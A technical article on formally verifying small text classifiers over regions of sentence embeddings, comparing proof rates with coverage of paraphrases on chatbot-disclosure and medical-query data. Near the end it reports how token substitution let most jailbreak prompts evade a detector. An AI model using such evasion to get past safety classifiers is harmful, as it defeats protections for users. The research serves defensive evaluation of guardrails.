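# Choosing the size of embedding regions for verifying language classifiers: proof against coverage of paraphrases

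## What it means to verify a region of sentence embeddings

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "spam" or "not spam", to a piece of writing. Its developers usually test it on sentences they held back from training, but this measures its behaviour only on those sentences. Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that the classifier gives the same label to every input in a region, including inputs nobody has tried. Researchers developed the method mainly for image classifiers, where the region is a set of slightly altered pictures. For text, the natural counterpart would be the set of all rewordings of a sentence, but nobody knows how to specify that set.

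### One question, many wordings

Several proposed laws would require a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine whenever a user asks. Users can ask this in endlessly many ways, such as "Are you a Robot?", "Am I speaking with a person?" or "Aren't you a chatbot?". *NLP verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a small classifier in front of the chatbot, used only to recognise this question. Any input it recognises as this question goes to a tightly controlled, rule-based program instead of to the language model.

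Their training data came from the R-U-A-Robot dataset, 6,800 English queries that its makers assembled from templates, crowd workers and existing sources. In *NLP Verification*, the preprint of the same article, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) report that 2,720 queries call for disclosure, 3,400 do not, and 680 are unclear. The researchers counted the unclear queries as calling for disclosure, since disclosing needlessly does less harm than failing to disclose when it is called for.

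The system has two parts, a sentence encoder and a classifier. The encoder is a fixed model that maps a sentence to a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding. The group used Sentence-BERT, a transformer (the neural-network design behind today's language models) trained to give sentences of similar meaning nearby embeddings. *ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023) describes the software that prepares the data. Sentence-BERT produces 384 numbers per sentence, and the software reduces that count with principal component analysis, a standard statistical compression method. The classifier in the later experiments takes 30 numbers per sentence.

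The second part is that classifier, a tiny network with roughly 4,200 adjustable weights. It passes the 30 numbers through a layer of 128 units, computes a score for each of the two labels, and picks the label with the higher score. If $E$ is the encoder (compression included) and $N$ is the classifier, the system's answer to a sentence $s$ is $N(E(s))$. The system was right on 93.6% of held-out robot questions, but this doesn't guarantee a correct answer for any wording outside the test set.

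### Why the proof starts after the encoder

Ideally the proof would cover every step from the words to the label, but the encoder is too large. BERT, the model family behind Sentence-BERT, has about 110 million weights in its base version, and Casadio and colleagues say the strongest verifier, α,β-CROWN, can handle networks with tens of millions. Depth is also a problem. A verifier that uses approximate bounds loosens them a little at every layer, and in a deep transformer the final bound is too loose to prove anything. Earlier researchers verified whole transformers, but Casadio and colleagues note that these had at most three layers.

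The usual compromise is to treat the encoder as given and verify only $N$. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) goes further and verifies only the last layer of guardrail classifiers, which screen prompts to a language model for harmful content. It lists analyzing the full system as an open problem.

A proof about a region of sentence embeddings applies to the vectors in that region. How the result applies to sentences depends on the encoder, which the proof does not cover.

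### Regions and their shapes

A region is a set of points in the embedding space over which someone wants to prove a property of the classifier. The simplest way to make one is to take the embedding $\hat x$ of a known sentence and include everything within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it. That is a ball:

$$B(\hat x,\varepsilon)=\{x : \lVert x-\hat x\rVert\le\varepsilon\}.$$

With ordinary straight-line distance the ball is round. If distance means instead the largest difference in any single coordinate, the same formula gives an ε-cube:

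$$C(\hat x,\varepsilon)=\{x : |x_j-\hat x_j|\le\varepsilon \text{ for every coordinate } j\}.$$

Papers often write "ε-ball" for either one, so a reader has to check which distance the researchers used.

An ε-cube extends equally far in every direction. A box (hyper-rectangle in the papers) drops that restriction and sets a separate lower limit $l_j$ and upper limit $u_j$ for each coordinate:

$$H=\{x : l_j\le x_j\le u_j \text{ for every } j\}.$$

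The limits can be computed from sentences. Casadio and colleagues start with "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" and generate six variants by rules, such as dropping a word or changing the tense of a verb. They embed all seven sentences and take the smallest and largest value in each coordinate as the limits. The resulting rewording box, which they call a semantic subspace, is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of the sentence and its variants.

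Even the smallest box contains a lot of space that lies near none of the seven points, mostly towards its corners, and in 30 dimensions a box has about a billion corners. The convex hull fits more closely. It consists of all weighted averages of the embedded points $x_1,\dots,x_p$:

$$\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{p}\lambda_i x_i : \lambda_i\ge 0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{p}\lambda_i=1\Big\}.$$

In two dimensions this is the outline of a rubber band stretched around the points.

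The hull is much more precise than a box, but nearly everyone uses boxes, partly because they are easier to compute. Casadio and colleagues give a bound on the computation needed to build a hull around $p$ points in $m$ dimensions that grows like $p^{m/2}$, so at 30 dimensions doubling the number of points multiplies the bound by about 33,000. A box needs only two limits per coordinate. Boxes also work with all verifiers, while most of the leading ones do not support even moderately more flexible shapes. A box is a safe substitute for the hull because, in each coordinate, a weighted average of the points lies between their smallest and largest values. The hull therefore sits inside the box, and a proof for the box covers the hull. However, the verifier must also prove the property at the corners of the box that lie outside the hull.

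### How a verifier proves a box

The arithmetic is easiest to see in the case that Kezins and colleagues treat, a last layer that computes a single weighted sum $z=\sum_i w_i x_i+b$ and assigns the label "harmful" when $z$ exceeds a threshold. The worst point of a box is the one with the lowest $z$. Each coordinate contributes its own term to the sum, so one can minimise the terms separately:

$$z_{\min}=\sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\ w_i u_i)+b.$$

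If $z_{\min}$ meets the threshold, so does every other point in the box. One pass through the coordinates is enough to check this exactly, without a search.

For an ε-cube, the formula simplifies to the score at the centre minus $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. For example, with weights 2 and −1, a bias $b$ of 0.1 and a threshold of zero, a sentence at (0.4, 0.3) scores 0.6, and the worst score in the cube is $0.6-3\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the worst score is 0.3, so the proof succeeds. It fails at $\varepsilon=0.2$ and above.

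The robot-question classifier is harder to verify because of its middle layer. Each of the layer's 128 units outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so its response is linear on each side of zero, with a bend at zero. A complete verifier such as Marabou can split the problem into cases, unit by unit, until only linear problems remain, and given enough time it always reaches a yes or no answer. An incomplete verifier such as ERAN encloses the bent response in simpler linear bounds. This is faster, but the bounds are loose, so the result may be "unknown". An unproved region may therefore contain a real counterexample, or the verifier may have been unable to determine the answer.

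These tools share a standard format, which the field's annual contest enforces. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that a specification describes the counterexample, a point inside the box at which some other label scores highest. If the verifier shows that no such point exists, the property holds and the result is "UNSAT". If it finds one, the result is "SAT", short for satisfiable, which newcomers can mistake for success. Several of the competing teams entered a benchmark named safeNLP, so the contest already covers language problems as well as image ones.

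### What a certificate establishes

A certificate is a completed proof for one region $S$ and one label $c$:

$$N(x)=c\quad\text{for every } x\in S.$$

So any sentence whose embedding falls in $S$ gets the label $c$, even if no one has written it before. Testing cannot guarantee this, because $S$ contains infinitely many points.

The developer wants assurance about sentences before users type them, which requires knowing which sentences fall in $S$. Once a user has typed a sentence, a program can easily embed it and check whether its 30 coordinates lie within the limits of the box, but by then the classifier can label the sentence anyway. The certificate does not list the sentences in $S$ or guarantee that $S$ contains any sentence besides the one at its centre.

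The proof also doesn't establish that the label is correct for every sentence in $S$. Casadio and colleagues asked Vicuna, an open chatbot model, to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the other party is human. If both embeddings lie in a proved region, the classifier is guaranteed to label both sentences as asking whether the other party is a robot, which is wrong for the second.

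Failed proofs are hard to interpret because a counterexample may be a point that no text maps to. Kezins and colleagues found counterexamples in every box configuration they tried, but could not turn any of these vectors back into a prompt. To check whether the classifiers also failed on real text, they ran them on the known harmful prompts from which they had built the boxes. Some of these prompts scored far below the threshold, so no verifier, however precise, could verify the boxes that contained them.

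### The embedding gap

These difficulties come from the embedding gap, the mismatch between a geometric region and the set of sentences it is meant to represent. Mathematically, the gap exists because sentences are discrete. No sentence lies halfway between "Are you a robot?" and "Are you a robt?", for example. The sentences of up to fifty words form a finite set, so their embeddings are separate points that take up none of a box's volume. Almost no vector in the box is the embedding of a sentence, so the encoder has no exact inverse and a person cannot inspect a region by reading its contents.

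Proofs over small regions are more useful for images than for sentences. If you change every pixel of a photograph slightly, the result is still a photograph, usually of the same thing, so a proof over a small cube of pixel values covers pictures that a camera might really take. Copying the method to sentences yields what Casadio and colleagues call a "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless result", since even a small region around a sentence can contain no other sentences. For images, the problem arises only when the cube is large enough to include distortions that nobody could recognise.

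Researchers also use the term for a second fault, in which the encoder places sentences with different meanings close together. The Vicuna rewording would be an example. This fault would remain even if every vector corresponded to a sentence, because no encoder makes closeness in the embedding space match closeness in meaning perfectly.

### Four measures

Since a certificate leaves so much open, researchers need several numbers to judge a set of regions $S_1,\dots,S_l$. The traditional one is the verification rate, which the papers call verifiability or verification success rate. It is the share of the chosen regions that the verifier proves:

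$$\frac{\text{number of regions proved}}{l}.$$

Every region counts equally here, however small or empty. A developer could reach 100% with regions that contain no unseen sentence at all.

Coverage addresses that weakness. Take a stated set $V$ of embedded rewordings, which in practice a program generates by misspelling, rearranging or rephrasing known sentences, and compute the share of them that falls in at least one region:

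$$\frac{|V\cap(S_1\cup\dots\cup S_l)|}{|V|}.$$

Casadio and colleagues introduced this measure and called it generalisability. It is always relative to $V$, so a coverage of 50% means that half of the generated test rewordings are covered. The share of what users will type that is covered may differ a good deal.

The formula also counts regions that no verifier has proved. Verified coverage is the fraction of test rewordings that fall inside a proved region, and it is the relevant measure for guarantees. It can be much lower than coverage. For example, if three of four regions are proved, and eight of ten test rewordings fall inside some region but only five fall inside a proved one, then the verification rate is 75%, coverage is 80%, and verified coverage is 50%.

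Contamination is the presence inside a region of sentences that should receive a different label. To measure it, Casadio and colleagues take a set $U$ of embedded sentences from the other class and compute the embedding error, the share of regions that contain at least one of them:

$$\frac{\text{number of regions } S_i \text{ with } U\cap S_i\ne\emptyset}{l}.$$

Casadio and colleagues called this measure falsifiability in the 2024 versions of the paper. It is coarse, since a region with one unwanted sentence counts the same as a region with a thousand. A value of zero means only that no member of $U$ fell inside any region.

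All four measures depend on the size of the regions. Enlarging a region can only make it harder to verify and can only add sentences to it, both wanted and unwanted. A useful region must be small enough to verify and large enough to contain the rewordings people actually use, and a size that meets both requirements may not exist.

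## What happens to proof and coverage as a region grows

Enlarging a region $S$ to a region $T$ that contains it can only add sentences and make the proof harder. Every point of $S$ is also a point of $T$, so a certificate for $T$ also holds for $S$ without rerunning the verifier. A certificate for $S$ does not carry over to $T$, because any of the extra points may be a counterexample.

The ε-cubes around a sentence are nested, so each correctly labelled sentence has a critical size. The classifier gives the right label throughout every smaller cube and fails somewhere in every larger one. Across a dataset, the share of cubes that a perfect verifier could prove is the share of sentences whose critical size exceeds ε. This share never rises as ε grows, and it starts below 100% because cubes around sentences that the classifier already mislabels fail at any size.

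Verified coverage depends on both trends. It is practically zero at ε = 0 because each cube is a single point, and zero at some large ε because no cube has a certificate. It peaks somewhere in between, and the height of that peak matters in practice.

None of this follows for regions that aren't nested. Bigger regions still tend to be harder to prove, but a long, thin box can have more volume than a cube and hold more rewordings while avoiding the points where the label changes. Rewording boxes are built in the hope of achieving this.

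### From tiny cubes to one box for the whole class

Casadio and colleagues compared three sizes of region on two datasets. The first is the set of chatbot questions, which includes 3,400 that call for disclosure. The second contains 2,917 Reddit queries, of which 1,417 are medical and 1,500 are not. A chatbot might need to recognise the medical queries to avoid giving advice on them. Below, "positive" means a question that calls for disclosure in the first dataset and a medical query in the second.

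The set-up for both was Sentence-BERT embeddings compressed to 30 numbers, the small classifier with 128 middle units, and the incomplete verifier ERAN. The smallest regions were cubes with ε = 0.005, one around each positive training sentence (989 in the medical set). The next smallest were cubes with ε = 0.05 around the same sentences.

The largest region was a single box for the whole positive class. Casadio and colleagues started with the smallest box around all the positive training sentences. Whenever a sentence of the other class lay inside, they shrank the box by moving one face just past that sentence, choosing the coordinate that excluded the fewest positive sentences. To measure coverage, they generated 144,500 variants of the chatbot questions and 11,209 of the medical ones, mostly by misspelling or rearranging them.

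| Regions | Average volume | Share ERAN proved | Share of rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, ε = 0.005 | $10^{-60}$ | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| Chatbot, ε = 0.05 | $10^{-30}$ | 0% | 38.47% |
| Chatbot, class-wide box | $7.55\times10^{-11}$ | 0% | 50.91% |
| Medical, ε = 0.005 | $10^{-60}$ | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Medical, ε = 0.05 | $10^{-30}$ | 5% | 28.49% |
| Medical, class-wide box | $2.6\times10^{-9}$ | 0% | 37.13% |

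At the smallest size, ERAN verified most of the cubes, but they contained almost no rewordings. The 989 medical cubes together contained 10 of the 11,209 rewordings. Casadio and colleagues had predicted in 2023 that provable cubes would contain this few.

Making ε ten times larger raised coverage about 20-fold for the chatbot questions and about 300-fold for the medical ones, but ERAN could then verify almost none of the cubes. The class-wide box covered only 12 and 9 percentage points more than these larger cubes, respectively. It could have covered less, because the cubes around the outermost sentences extend beyond it. The box was meant to hold the whole class, but about half of the chatbot rewordings and nearly two-thirds of the medical ones fall outside it.

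One sentence in the article overstates the results for the middle size, ε = 0.05. It gives coverage of up to 48% at the expense of "only up to 5%" verifiability, but the highest coverage in the article's table for cubes of that size is 38.47%. The 48% probably comes from the word-level rewording boxes, which covered 47.67%. The sentence also combines the best coverage, from the chatbot dataset, with the best verification rate, from the other dataset. ERAN verified none of the chatbot cubes that reached 38.47% coverage.

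The researchers also made regions of some intermediate sizes, between the cubes and the class-wide box. They used k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of groups, and drew a box around each group.

| Number of boxes | Chatbot: average volume | Chatbot: share ERAN proved | Medical: average volume | Medical: share ERAN proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $1.02\times10^{-16}$ | 0% | $6.56\times10^{-15}$ | 0% |
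| 100 | $6.23\times10^{-18}$ | 1.33% | $3.25\times10^{-17}$ | 0% |
| 200 | $3.31\times10^{-20}$ | 0.52% | $4.67\times10^{-19}$ | 2.10% |
| 250 | $6.42\times10^{-22}$ | 0.41% | $2.42\times10^{-20}$ | 4.08% |

In the chatbot data, 1.33% of 100 boxes, 0.52% of 200 and 0.41% of 250 all come to about one proved box. The percentage falls only because the number of boxes rises, not because smaller boxes are harder to prove. In the medical data, the number of proved boxes grows from about 4 out of 200 to about 10 out of 250. In both datasets, grouping the sentences left nearly every box unproved.

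### How much of the coverage comes with a proof

Multiplying coverage by the verification rate gives a rough estimate of verified coverage. The estimate assumes that proved cubes contain as many rewordings as unproved ones. This may be wrong, because the cubes that are easiest to prove could lie where rewordings are sparser or denser than elsewhere in the embedding space.

A later experiment by the same group provides an indirect check of this approximation. Its boxes contained all the test rewordings, so the product equals the verification rate. For the classifier without special training, the verification rate was 2.56% on the chatbot questions and 58.71% on the medical ones, and the measured verified coverage was 2.85% and 58.82%. The approximation worked well for those boxes, but cubes could behave differently.

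Casadio and colleagues also ran the complete verifier Marabou on the ε = 0.05 cubes, and it verified 1.79% of the chatbot cubes and 37.96% of the medical ones. The estimates below use ERAN's rates for the smallest and largest regions.

| Rough verified coverage | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.05, with ERAN | ε = 0.05, with Marabou | Class-wide box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 1.7% | 0% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Medical | 0.09% | 1.4% | 10.8% | 0% |

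In the medical data, the middle size is clearly the best of the three. With Marabou, it gives roughly a hundred times the verified coverage of the tiny cubes, so the 2023 prediction was too pessimistic for this dataset. In the chatbot data, the tiny cubes do better but still leave about 98% of the rewordings without a guarantee. Three sizes are too few to locate the peak in either dataset, and some ε between 0.005 and 0.05 may beat both cube sizes on the chatbot questions.

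The two datasets probably differ because negative examples lie closer to the positive ones in the chatbot dataset. Some, such as "Are you a liar", are worded much like positive examples. Most non-medical queries are presumably about something else, so a cube around a medical question can grow larger before it reaches the other class.

### The margin sets the limit

With a linear score it is possible to calculate exactly when a growing region will fail. The centre's score is its margin, the amount by which it clears a threshold of zero, and the worst score in an ε-cube is lower by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. Setting the worst score to zero gives the critical size:

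$$\varepsilon^*=\frac{w\cdot\hat x+b}{\sum_i|w_i|}.$$

With weights $w=(2,-1)$ and bias $b=0.5$, a sentence embedded at $(1,1)$ has a margin of $2-1+0.5=1.5$. The absolute weights add up to 3, so the largest cube around the sentence with no negative scores has ε = 1.5/3 = 0.5. At that size, the corner $(0.5,\,1.5)$ scores exactly zero. Any larger cube contains points with a negative score, so even a better verifier could not verify it.

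A ball around the same sentence can have a radius of 0.67. For a ball, the denominator is the ordinary length of the weight vector, $\sqrt{2^2+1^2}\approx2.24$, and $1.5/2.24\approx0.67$. The cube's ε is limited to 0.5 because its corner is then about 0.71 from the centre, in a direction where the score falls quickly. The difference grows with the number of dimensions $d$. If all the weights have the same magnitude, the ball's radius can be $\sqrt d$ times the cube's ε, or about 5.5 times in 30 dimensions. Robustness figures for balls and cubes are therefore not comparable.

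By the same formula, a linear classifier's verification rate at ε is the share of sentences whose margin exceeds $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. As ε grows, sentences near the decision boundary fail verification first, and a few confidently classified ones may remain verifiable at quite large sizes.

### Why bends make large regions harder

Each unit in the robot-question classifier's middle layer has a bend where its input is zero, but within a small cube most units' inputs stay on one side of zero. The verifier can then treat those units as linear, and the calculation is nearly as simple as the one above. A unit is undecided if its input is negative at some points of the region and positive at others. This happens once ε times the sum of the unit's absolute weights exceeds the distance between zero and its input at the centre, so the number of undecided units never falls as the cube grows.

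A tiny network shows what undecided units do to a proof. Let $x$ range from −1 to 1, let one unit compute $\max(0,x)$ and another $\max(0,-x)$, and let the score be

$$1.5-\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x).$$

The two units add up to $|x|$, so the score's true minimum is 0.5 and the score is always positive. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, bounds each unit separately between 0 and 1, so it subtracts 1 twice and gets a lower bound of −0.5. The proof fails because this bound is computed with both units at 1, which no single value of $x$ can produce.

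Branching removes the problem. If $x$ is at least zero, the second unit outputs zero and the score is $1.5-x$, which is at least 0.5. If $x$ is at most zero, the first unit outputs zero and the same bound holds. Together the two cases prove the whole interval. Casadio and colleagues call the general procedure "branch and bound". The verifier computes a lower and an upper bound on the worst score, and it stops if the lower bound is positive or the upper bound is zero or less. Otherwise it picks an undecided unit, splits the problem in two and repeats. In the worst case, $k$ undecided units lead to $2^k$ cases, which is about a thousand for 10 units and a trillion for 40. Good verifiers settle most branches early, but a large region can still take longer to verify than the time available.

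ERAN's straight-line bounds avoid most of this loss of precision because they preserve the dependence on $x$. In the tiny network they are enough to recover the true minimum, but in general they leave some slack. If a unit's input ranges from $l<0$ to $u>0$, the best straight line above its output overshoots most where the input is zero, by $-lu/(u-l)$. This maximum overshoot is 0.5 for a range from −1 to 1, and 1 for a range from −2 to 2. A larger cube thus produces more undecided units and a greater error at each, and across 128 units the errors can add up to more than the margin.

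The errors also build up from layer to layer, and Casadio and colleagues report that interval bounds prove nothing of interest for networks with more than about ten layers. Their classifier has a single hidden layer, so the collapse at ε = 0.05 occurred on a network that is fairly easy to verify.

### A real counterexample or a failure to prove

Comparing the two verifiers at ε = 0.05 helps separate some of these causes. On the medical data, with the same classifier and the same 989 cubes, ERAN proved about 50 cubes and Marabou about 375. ERAN's bounds were therefore too loose to prove a true property in about a third of the cubes. On the chatbot data, switching from ERAN to Marabou raised the share of cubes proved only from 0% to 1.79%, so more precise bounds made little difference.

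Marabou may also have run out of time on some cubes that have no counterexample. In a comparison on a later classifier, another verifier proved a larger share of the same boxes than Marabou did, which suggests this happens in practice. The 37.96% is therefore a lower bound on the share of medical cubes for which the property holds.

The construction of the class-wide box almost guarantees a counterexample. The shrinking step places a face of the box $e^{-100}$ away from the embedding of the last unwanted sentence it removed, a distance far smaller than ordinary computer arithmetic can register. The finished box therefore contains a point practically identical to that embedding. Because the classifier's scores change continuously, if it labels the removed sentence correctly, it gives the neighbouring point the same label, which is wrong for the box. A verifier could prove the box only if the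 classifier got the removed sentence wrong. Casadio and colleagues acknowledge a closely related problem in a footnote. Variants of a removed sentence may remain inside the box, and if the classifier labels them correctly, no verifier can ever prove the box.

An alternative to proof is to search for actual rewordings that change the label. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, study this for classifiers that judge the sentiment of financial text. They consider paraphrases that stay close to the original according to a strong reference encoder but move far enough in the classifier's own representation to change the label. They point out that one such paraphrase is enough to show that the classifier is vulnerable, while a failed search through a finite list is inconclusive unless the list covers the possibilities densely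 enough.

An incomplete verifier can prove that the classifier is correct throughout a cube, but it may also fail to prove this when it is true. Running the verifier and a search through paraphrases on the same cube can settle more cases than either alone. A cube with neither a proof nor a known misclassified paraphrase remains undecided, and such cubes become more common as ε grows and the bounds loosen. The search also can't find counterexamples that no sentence maps to.

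### Why volume is a poor measure of size

The volumes in the first table span about 50 orders of magnitude, which exaggerates the differences between the regions. A cube with ε = 0.05 has sides of length 0.1, so its volume in 30 dimensions is $0.1^{30}=10^{-30}$. Making the sides ten times shorter reduces the volume by a factor of $10^{30}$, to $10^{-60}$.

The same effect applies to the class-wide box for the chatbot questions. Its volume is about $7.5\times10^{19}$ times that of the larger cube, but a cube of equal volume would have sides of 0.46, only 4.6 times as long as the larger cube's. A cube with the same volume as the medical box would have sides of 0.52. Cubes with the average volumes of the chatbot cluster boxes would have sides between 0.20 and 0.29.

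Whether a box can be verified depends more on its width in each coordinate than on its volume. With a linear score, the worst point of a box scores $\sum_i|w_i|h_i$ less than the centre, where $w_i$ is the weight on coordinate $i$ and $h_i$ is half the box's width in that coordinate. Extending the box a long way in a coordinate with a weight near zero barely lowers the worst score, while a little extra width in a heavily weighted coordinate may make the proof fail.

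Volume is also a poor guide to coverage, because sentences are not spread evenly through the space. Together, the chatbot cubes with ε = 0.05 fill about $5\times10^{-23}$ percent of the box that encloses the training data, but they contain 38.47% of the test rewordings.

The value of ε can mislead as well, because it measures distance along a single coordinate. A corner of the cube differs from the centre by ε in every coordinate at once, so in $d$ dimensions its straight-line distance from the centre is

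$$\sqrt{\varepsilon^2+\dots+\varepsilon^2}=\varepsilon\sqrt d.$$

At ε = 0.05, the distance from the cube's center to a corner is 0.27 in 30 dimensions and 0.98 in the 384 dimensions that Sentence-BERT produces. Many encoders scale their embeddings to length one, and researchers then compare sentences by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two vectors of length one at a distance $D$ have a cosine of $1-D^2/2$, so a distance of 0.98 corresponds to about 0.52. Casadio and colleagues later kept only generated rewordings with a cosine above 0.6. A cube with ε = 0.05 can therefore include vectors that they would have rejected as too dissimilar.

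In 30 dimensions, almost all of the cube's volume is in its corners. The ball that just touches the cube's faces fills only about two parts in a hundred trillion of the volume, and the rest lies farther than ε from the centre. A random point in the cube is typically about $\varepsilon\sqrt{d/3}$ from the centre, which for ε = 0.05 is 0.16 in 30 dimensions and 0.57 in 384.

Compressing the embeddings from 384 dimensions to 30 brings the corners closer, but sentences that share a cube after compression may differ a good deal in the 354 discarded dimensions. The same ε therefore describes different regions before and after compression, and a reader needs to know the number of dimensions and the scale of the embeddings to interpret ε.

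### A certified radius smaller than a typo

Comparing the radius with the distance that a real edit moves an embedding gives a more concrete sense of size. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, did this for a small classifier of toxic online comments. It is a state-space model, which reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary, here a vector of 8 numbers. At each word it multiplies the summary by a matrix $A$ and adds a contribution from the word's embedding:

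$$x_t=Ax_{t-1}+Bu_t.$$

The final score is linear in the word embeddings, so the proof has no nonlinearities to handle. The region allows every coordinate of every word's embedding to move by up to δ. With 32 coordinates per word and up to 64 words, as many as 2,048 coordinates can move at once. Thapliyal trained one version with a penalty that keeps the largest row sum of $|A|$ just below 1, so that the effect of an early change does not grow as the text goes on. Without the penalty, the largest row sum was 1.091, so the bound on this effect can grow by a factor of about 260 over 64 steps.

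The table gives the share of correctly classified comments that Thapliyal could certify at each radius.

| δ | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 59.2% | 41.0% |
| 0.0002 | 48.6% | 31.0% |
| 0.0005 | 36.9% | 9.7% |
| 0.001 | 25.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.002 | 12.7% | 0% |

The shares of comments certified fall steadily as the region grows, as the margin formula predicts. The classifier's average score on correctly classified toxic comments was only 0.14. At δ = 0.001, changes within the region could move most scores by between 0.11 and 0.18 in the penalised version, enough to use up a typical margin. At that radius, 11.8% of toxic comments were certified, a lower share than for comments overall, though the percentages are consistent with a sample of just 34 toxic comments.

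The computed range of scores can be wider than the true range, although Thapliyal calls it exact. Because the score is linear, multiplying out the whole recurrence before bounding it would give the exact range. Carrying a box from word to word can give a wider one because, as in the two-unit example, each coordinate of the summary takes its worst value separately, even though all of them depend on the same words. Some uncertified comments may therefore be safe, especially in the version without the penalty, where the extra width can compound over 64 steps.

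To relate δ to actual edits, Thapliyal measured the largest coordinate difference between the embeddings of a word and the same word with a letter missing, and between the embeddings of synonyms. The radius of 0.0001, at which the better version certified 59.2% of comments, is well below the average distance for a missing letter. A radius of 0.001 reaches only the closest synonyms, and the certified share drops to about a quarter. Reaching the main range of synonym distances takes a radius of about 0.005, which is larger than any in the table.

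Thapliyal presents this as a guide to orders of magnitude rather than a guarantee about edits. One reason is that a typo changes a single word, whereas the region lets every word move at once, so it is stricter than single-word edits require. The radius is therefore short partly because of the region's shape. If all 64 positions contributed equally to the score, a region that let only one word move could be 64 times as wide for the same margin.

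A second experiment in the same work shows that robustness to small movements may be a poor guide to robustness against changes of wording. Thapliyal built a larger detector for jailbreak prompts, which try to get a language model to produce harmful content. The formal certificates don't apply to this detector, so Thapliyal tested it with attacks. The first attack moved the embeddings of 20 harmful prompts continuously, within a straight-line distance of 0.5 over the whole prompt. The average score fell only from 3.681 to 3.675, and the detector still caught every prompt. The second attack replaced individual tokens (words or pieces of words) with others that had similar embeddings. Within ten steps, 28 of 30 direct requests evaded the detector, and an attacker with full access to the model succeeded with all 30. The replacements did not have to preserve the meaning, so some of the altered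 prompts may no longer have been harmful requests. Still, swapping a token can move an embedding much farther than the first attack allowed, so testing a region of that size would not have revealed the failures.

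## Comparing the farthest rewording with the nearest different sentence

Testing a series of radii shows how proof and coverage trade off, but not whether any radius could give both. For a single sentence, three distances determine whether one can, and a developer can estimate two of them before running a verifier.

### Three distances

Take a sentence $s$, a set $P$ of acceptable rewordings of it, and a set $Q$ of sentences that need a different label. The rewording distance runs from $s$ to the farthest member of $P$, and the other-label distance runs from $s$ to the nearest member of $Q$:

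$$d_{\text{reword}}=\max_{p\in P}\lVert E(p)-E(s)\rVert,\qquad d_{\text{other}}=\min_{q\in Q}\lVert E(q)-E(s)\rVert.$$

The provable radius $d_{\text{proof}}$ is the radius of the largest ball around $E(s)$ that the verifier can prove, which depends on the classifier's margin and on how loose the verifier's bounds are. A ball of radius $r$ is fully satisfactory if it holds every rewording, holds no sentence that needs another label, and has a certificate:

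$$d_{\text{reword}}\le r<d_{\text{other}}\quad\text{and}\quad r\le d_{\text{proof}}.$$

Such a radius exists exactly when $d_{\text{reword}}<d_{\text{other}}$ and $d_{\text{reword}}\le d_{\text{proof}}$. The same condition works for ε-cubes if we measure all three distances by the largest difference in any single coordinate.

A correctly labelled member of $Q$ rules out a proof for any ball that contains it. If the classifier mislabels the nearest member, however, the verifier can prove a ball with that mistake inside it, so the comparison with $d_{\text{other}}$ is still useful. It takes little compute, since it needs only the encoder and some labelled sentences, and it shows what needs repair. The encoder fixes both distances, so when $d_{\text{reword}}\ge d_{\text{other}}$, a better verifier or a retrained classifier cannot make the ball satisfactory.

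In practice $P$ and $Q$ are samples. Adding rewordings can only increase $d_{\text{reword}}$, and adding sentences of the other class can only reduce $d_{\text{other}}$. If the labels are right, a comparison that fails will therefore still fail with more data, but one that passes may fail once someone finds a farther rewording or a nearer sentence that needs another label.

### A sentence with a workable radius and one without

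The linear classifier from the previous section, with weights $(2,-1)$ and bias 0.5, has a provable radius of 0.67 around a sentence at $(1,1)$. Suppose the sentence has three known rewordings, and the nearest sentence with a different correct label lies at $(0.4,\,1.6)$.

| Sentence | Position | Distance from (1, 1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording A | (1.3, 1.2) | 0.36 | 1.9 |
| Rewording B | (0.8, 1.4) | 0.45 | 0.7 |
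| Rewording C | (1.1, 0.6) | 0.41 | 2.1 |
| Needs the other label | (0.4, 1.6) | 0.85 | −0.3 |

The farthest rewording is at a distance of 0.45, below both 0.85 and 0.67. A ball with any radius from 0.45 to 0.67 holds all three rewordings, excludes the other sentence and has a proof.

Suppose we add a fourth rewording, D, at $(1.8,\,1.6)$. It lies 1.00 from the original, so a ball that reaches it also contains the different sentence at distance 0.85. No radius can now include every rewording and exclude that sentence, although the classifier labels all the sentences correctly and gives D the highest score of any rewording, 2.5.

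A fourth rewording at a distance of 0.75 would cause a milder problem. A ball could then include all the rewordings and exclude the unwanted sentence, but it would extend past the provable radius. Retraining the classifier to increase its margin might make the larger ball provable.

### Allowing a few exceptions

One unusual rewording can make the comparison fail, because $d_{\text{reword}}$ is a maximum. A developer might instead look for a ball that covers 90% of the rewordings and contains at most 1% of the sentences that need a different label. Let $r_{90}$ be the smallest radius that covers 90% of $P$, and let $r_1$ be the largest radius that contains at most 1% of $Q$. A suitable ball exists if $r_{90} \le r_1$ and $r_{90} \le d_{\text{proof}}$. If the sentence above had ten rewordings, nine within 0.45 and one at 1.00, a radius between 0.45 and 0.67 would again work.

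The classifier mislabels every unwanted sentence inside a proved ball, so the 1% allowance permits guaranteed mistakes without making the proof easier.

The percentage also depends on what $Q$ contains. One percent of the 3,400 chatbot questions that do not call for disclosure is 34 questions. Adding 30,600 sentences about cooking to $Q$ raises that 1% to 340 sentences, all of which could be close misses such as "Are you a liar". A fair test needs a $Q$ made up mostly of sentences that the classifier might confuse with $s$.

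### A different meaning may not need a different label

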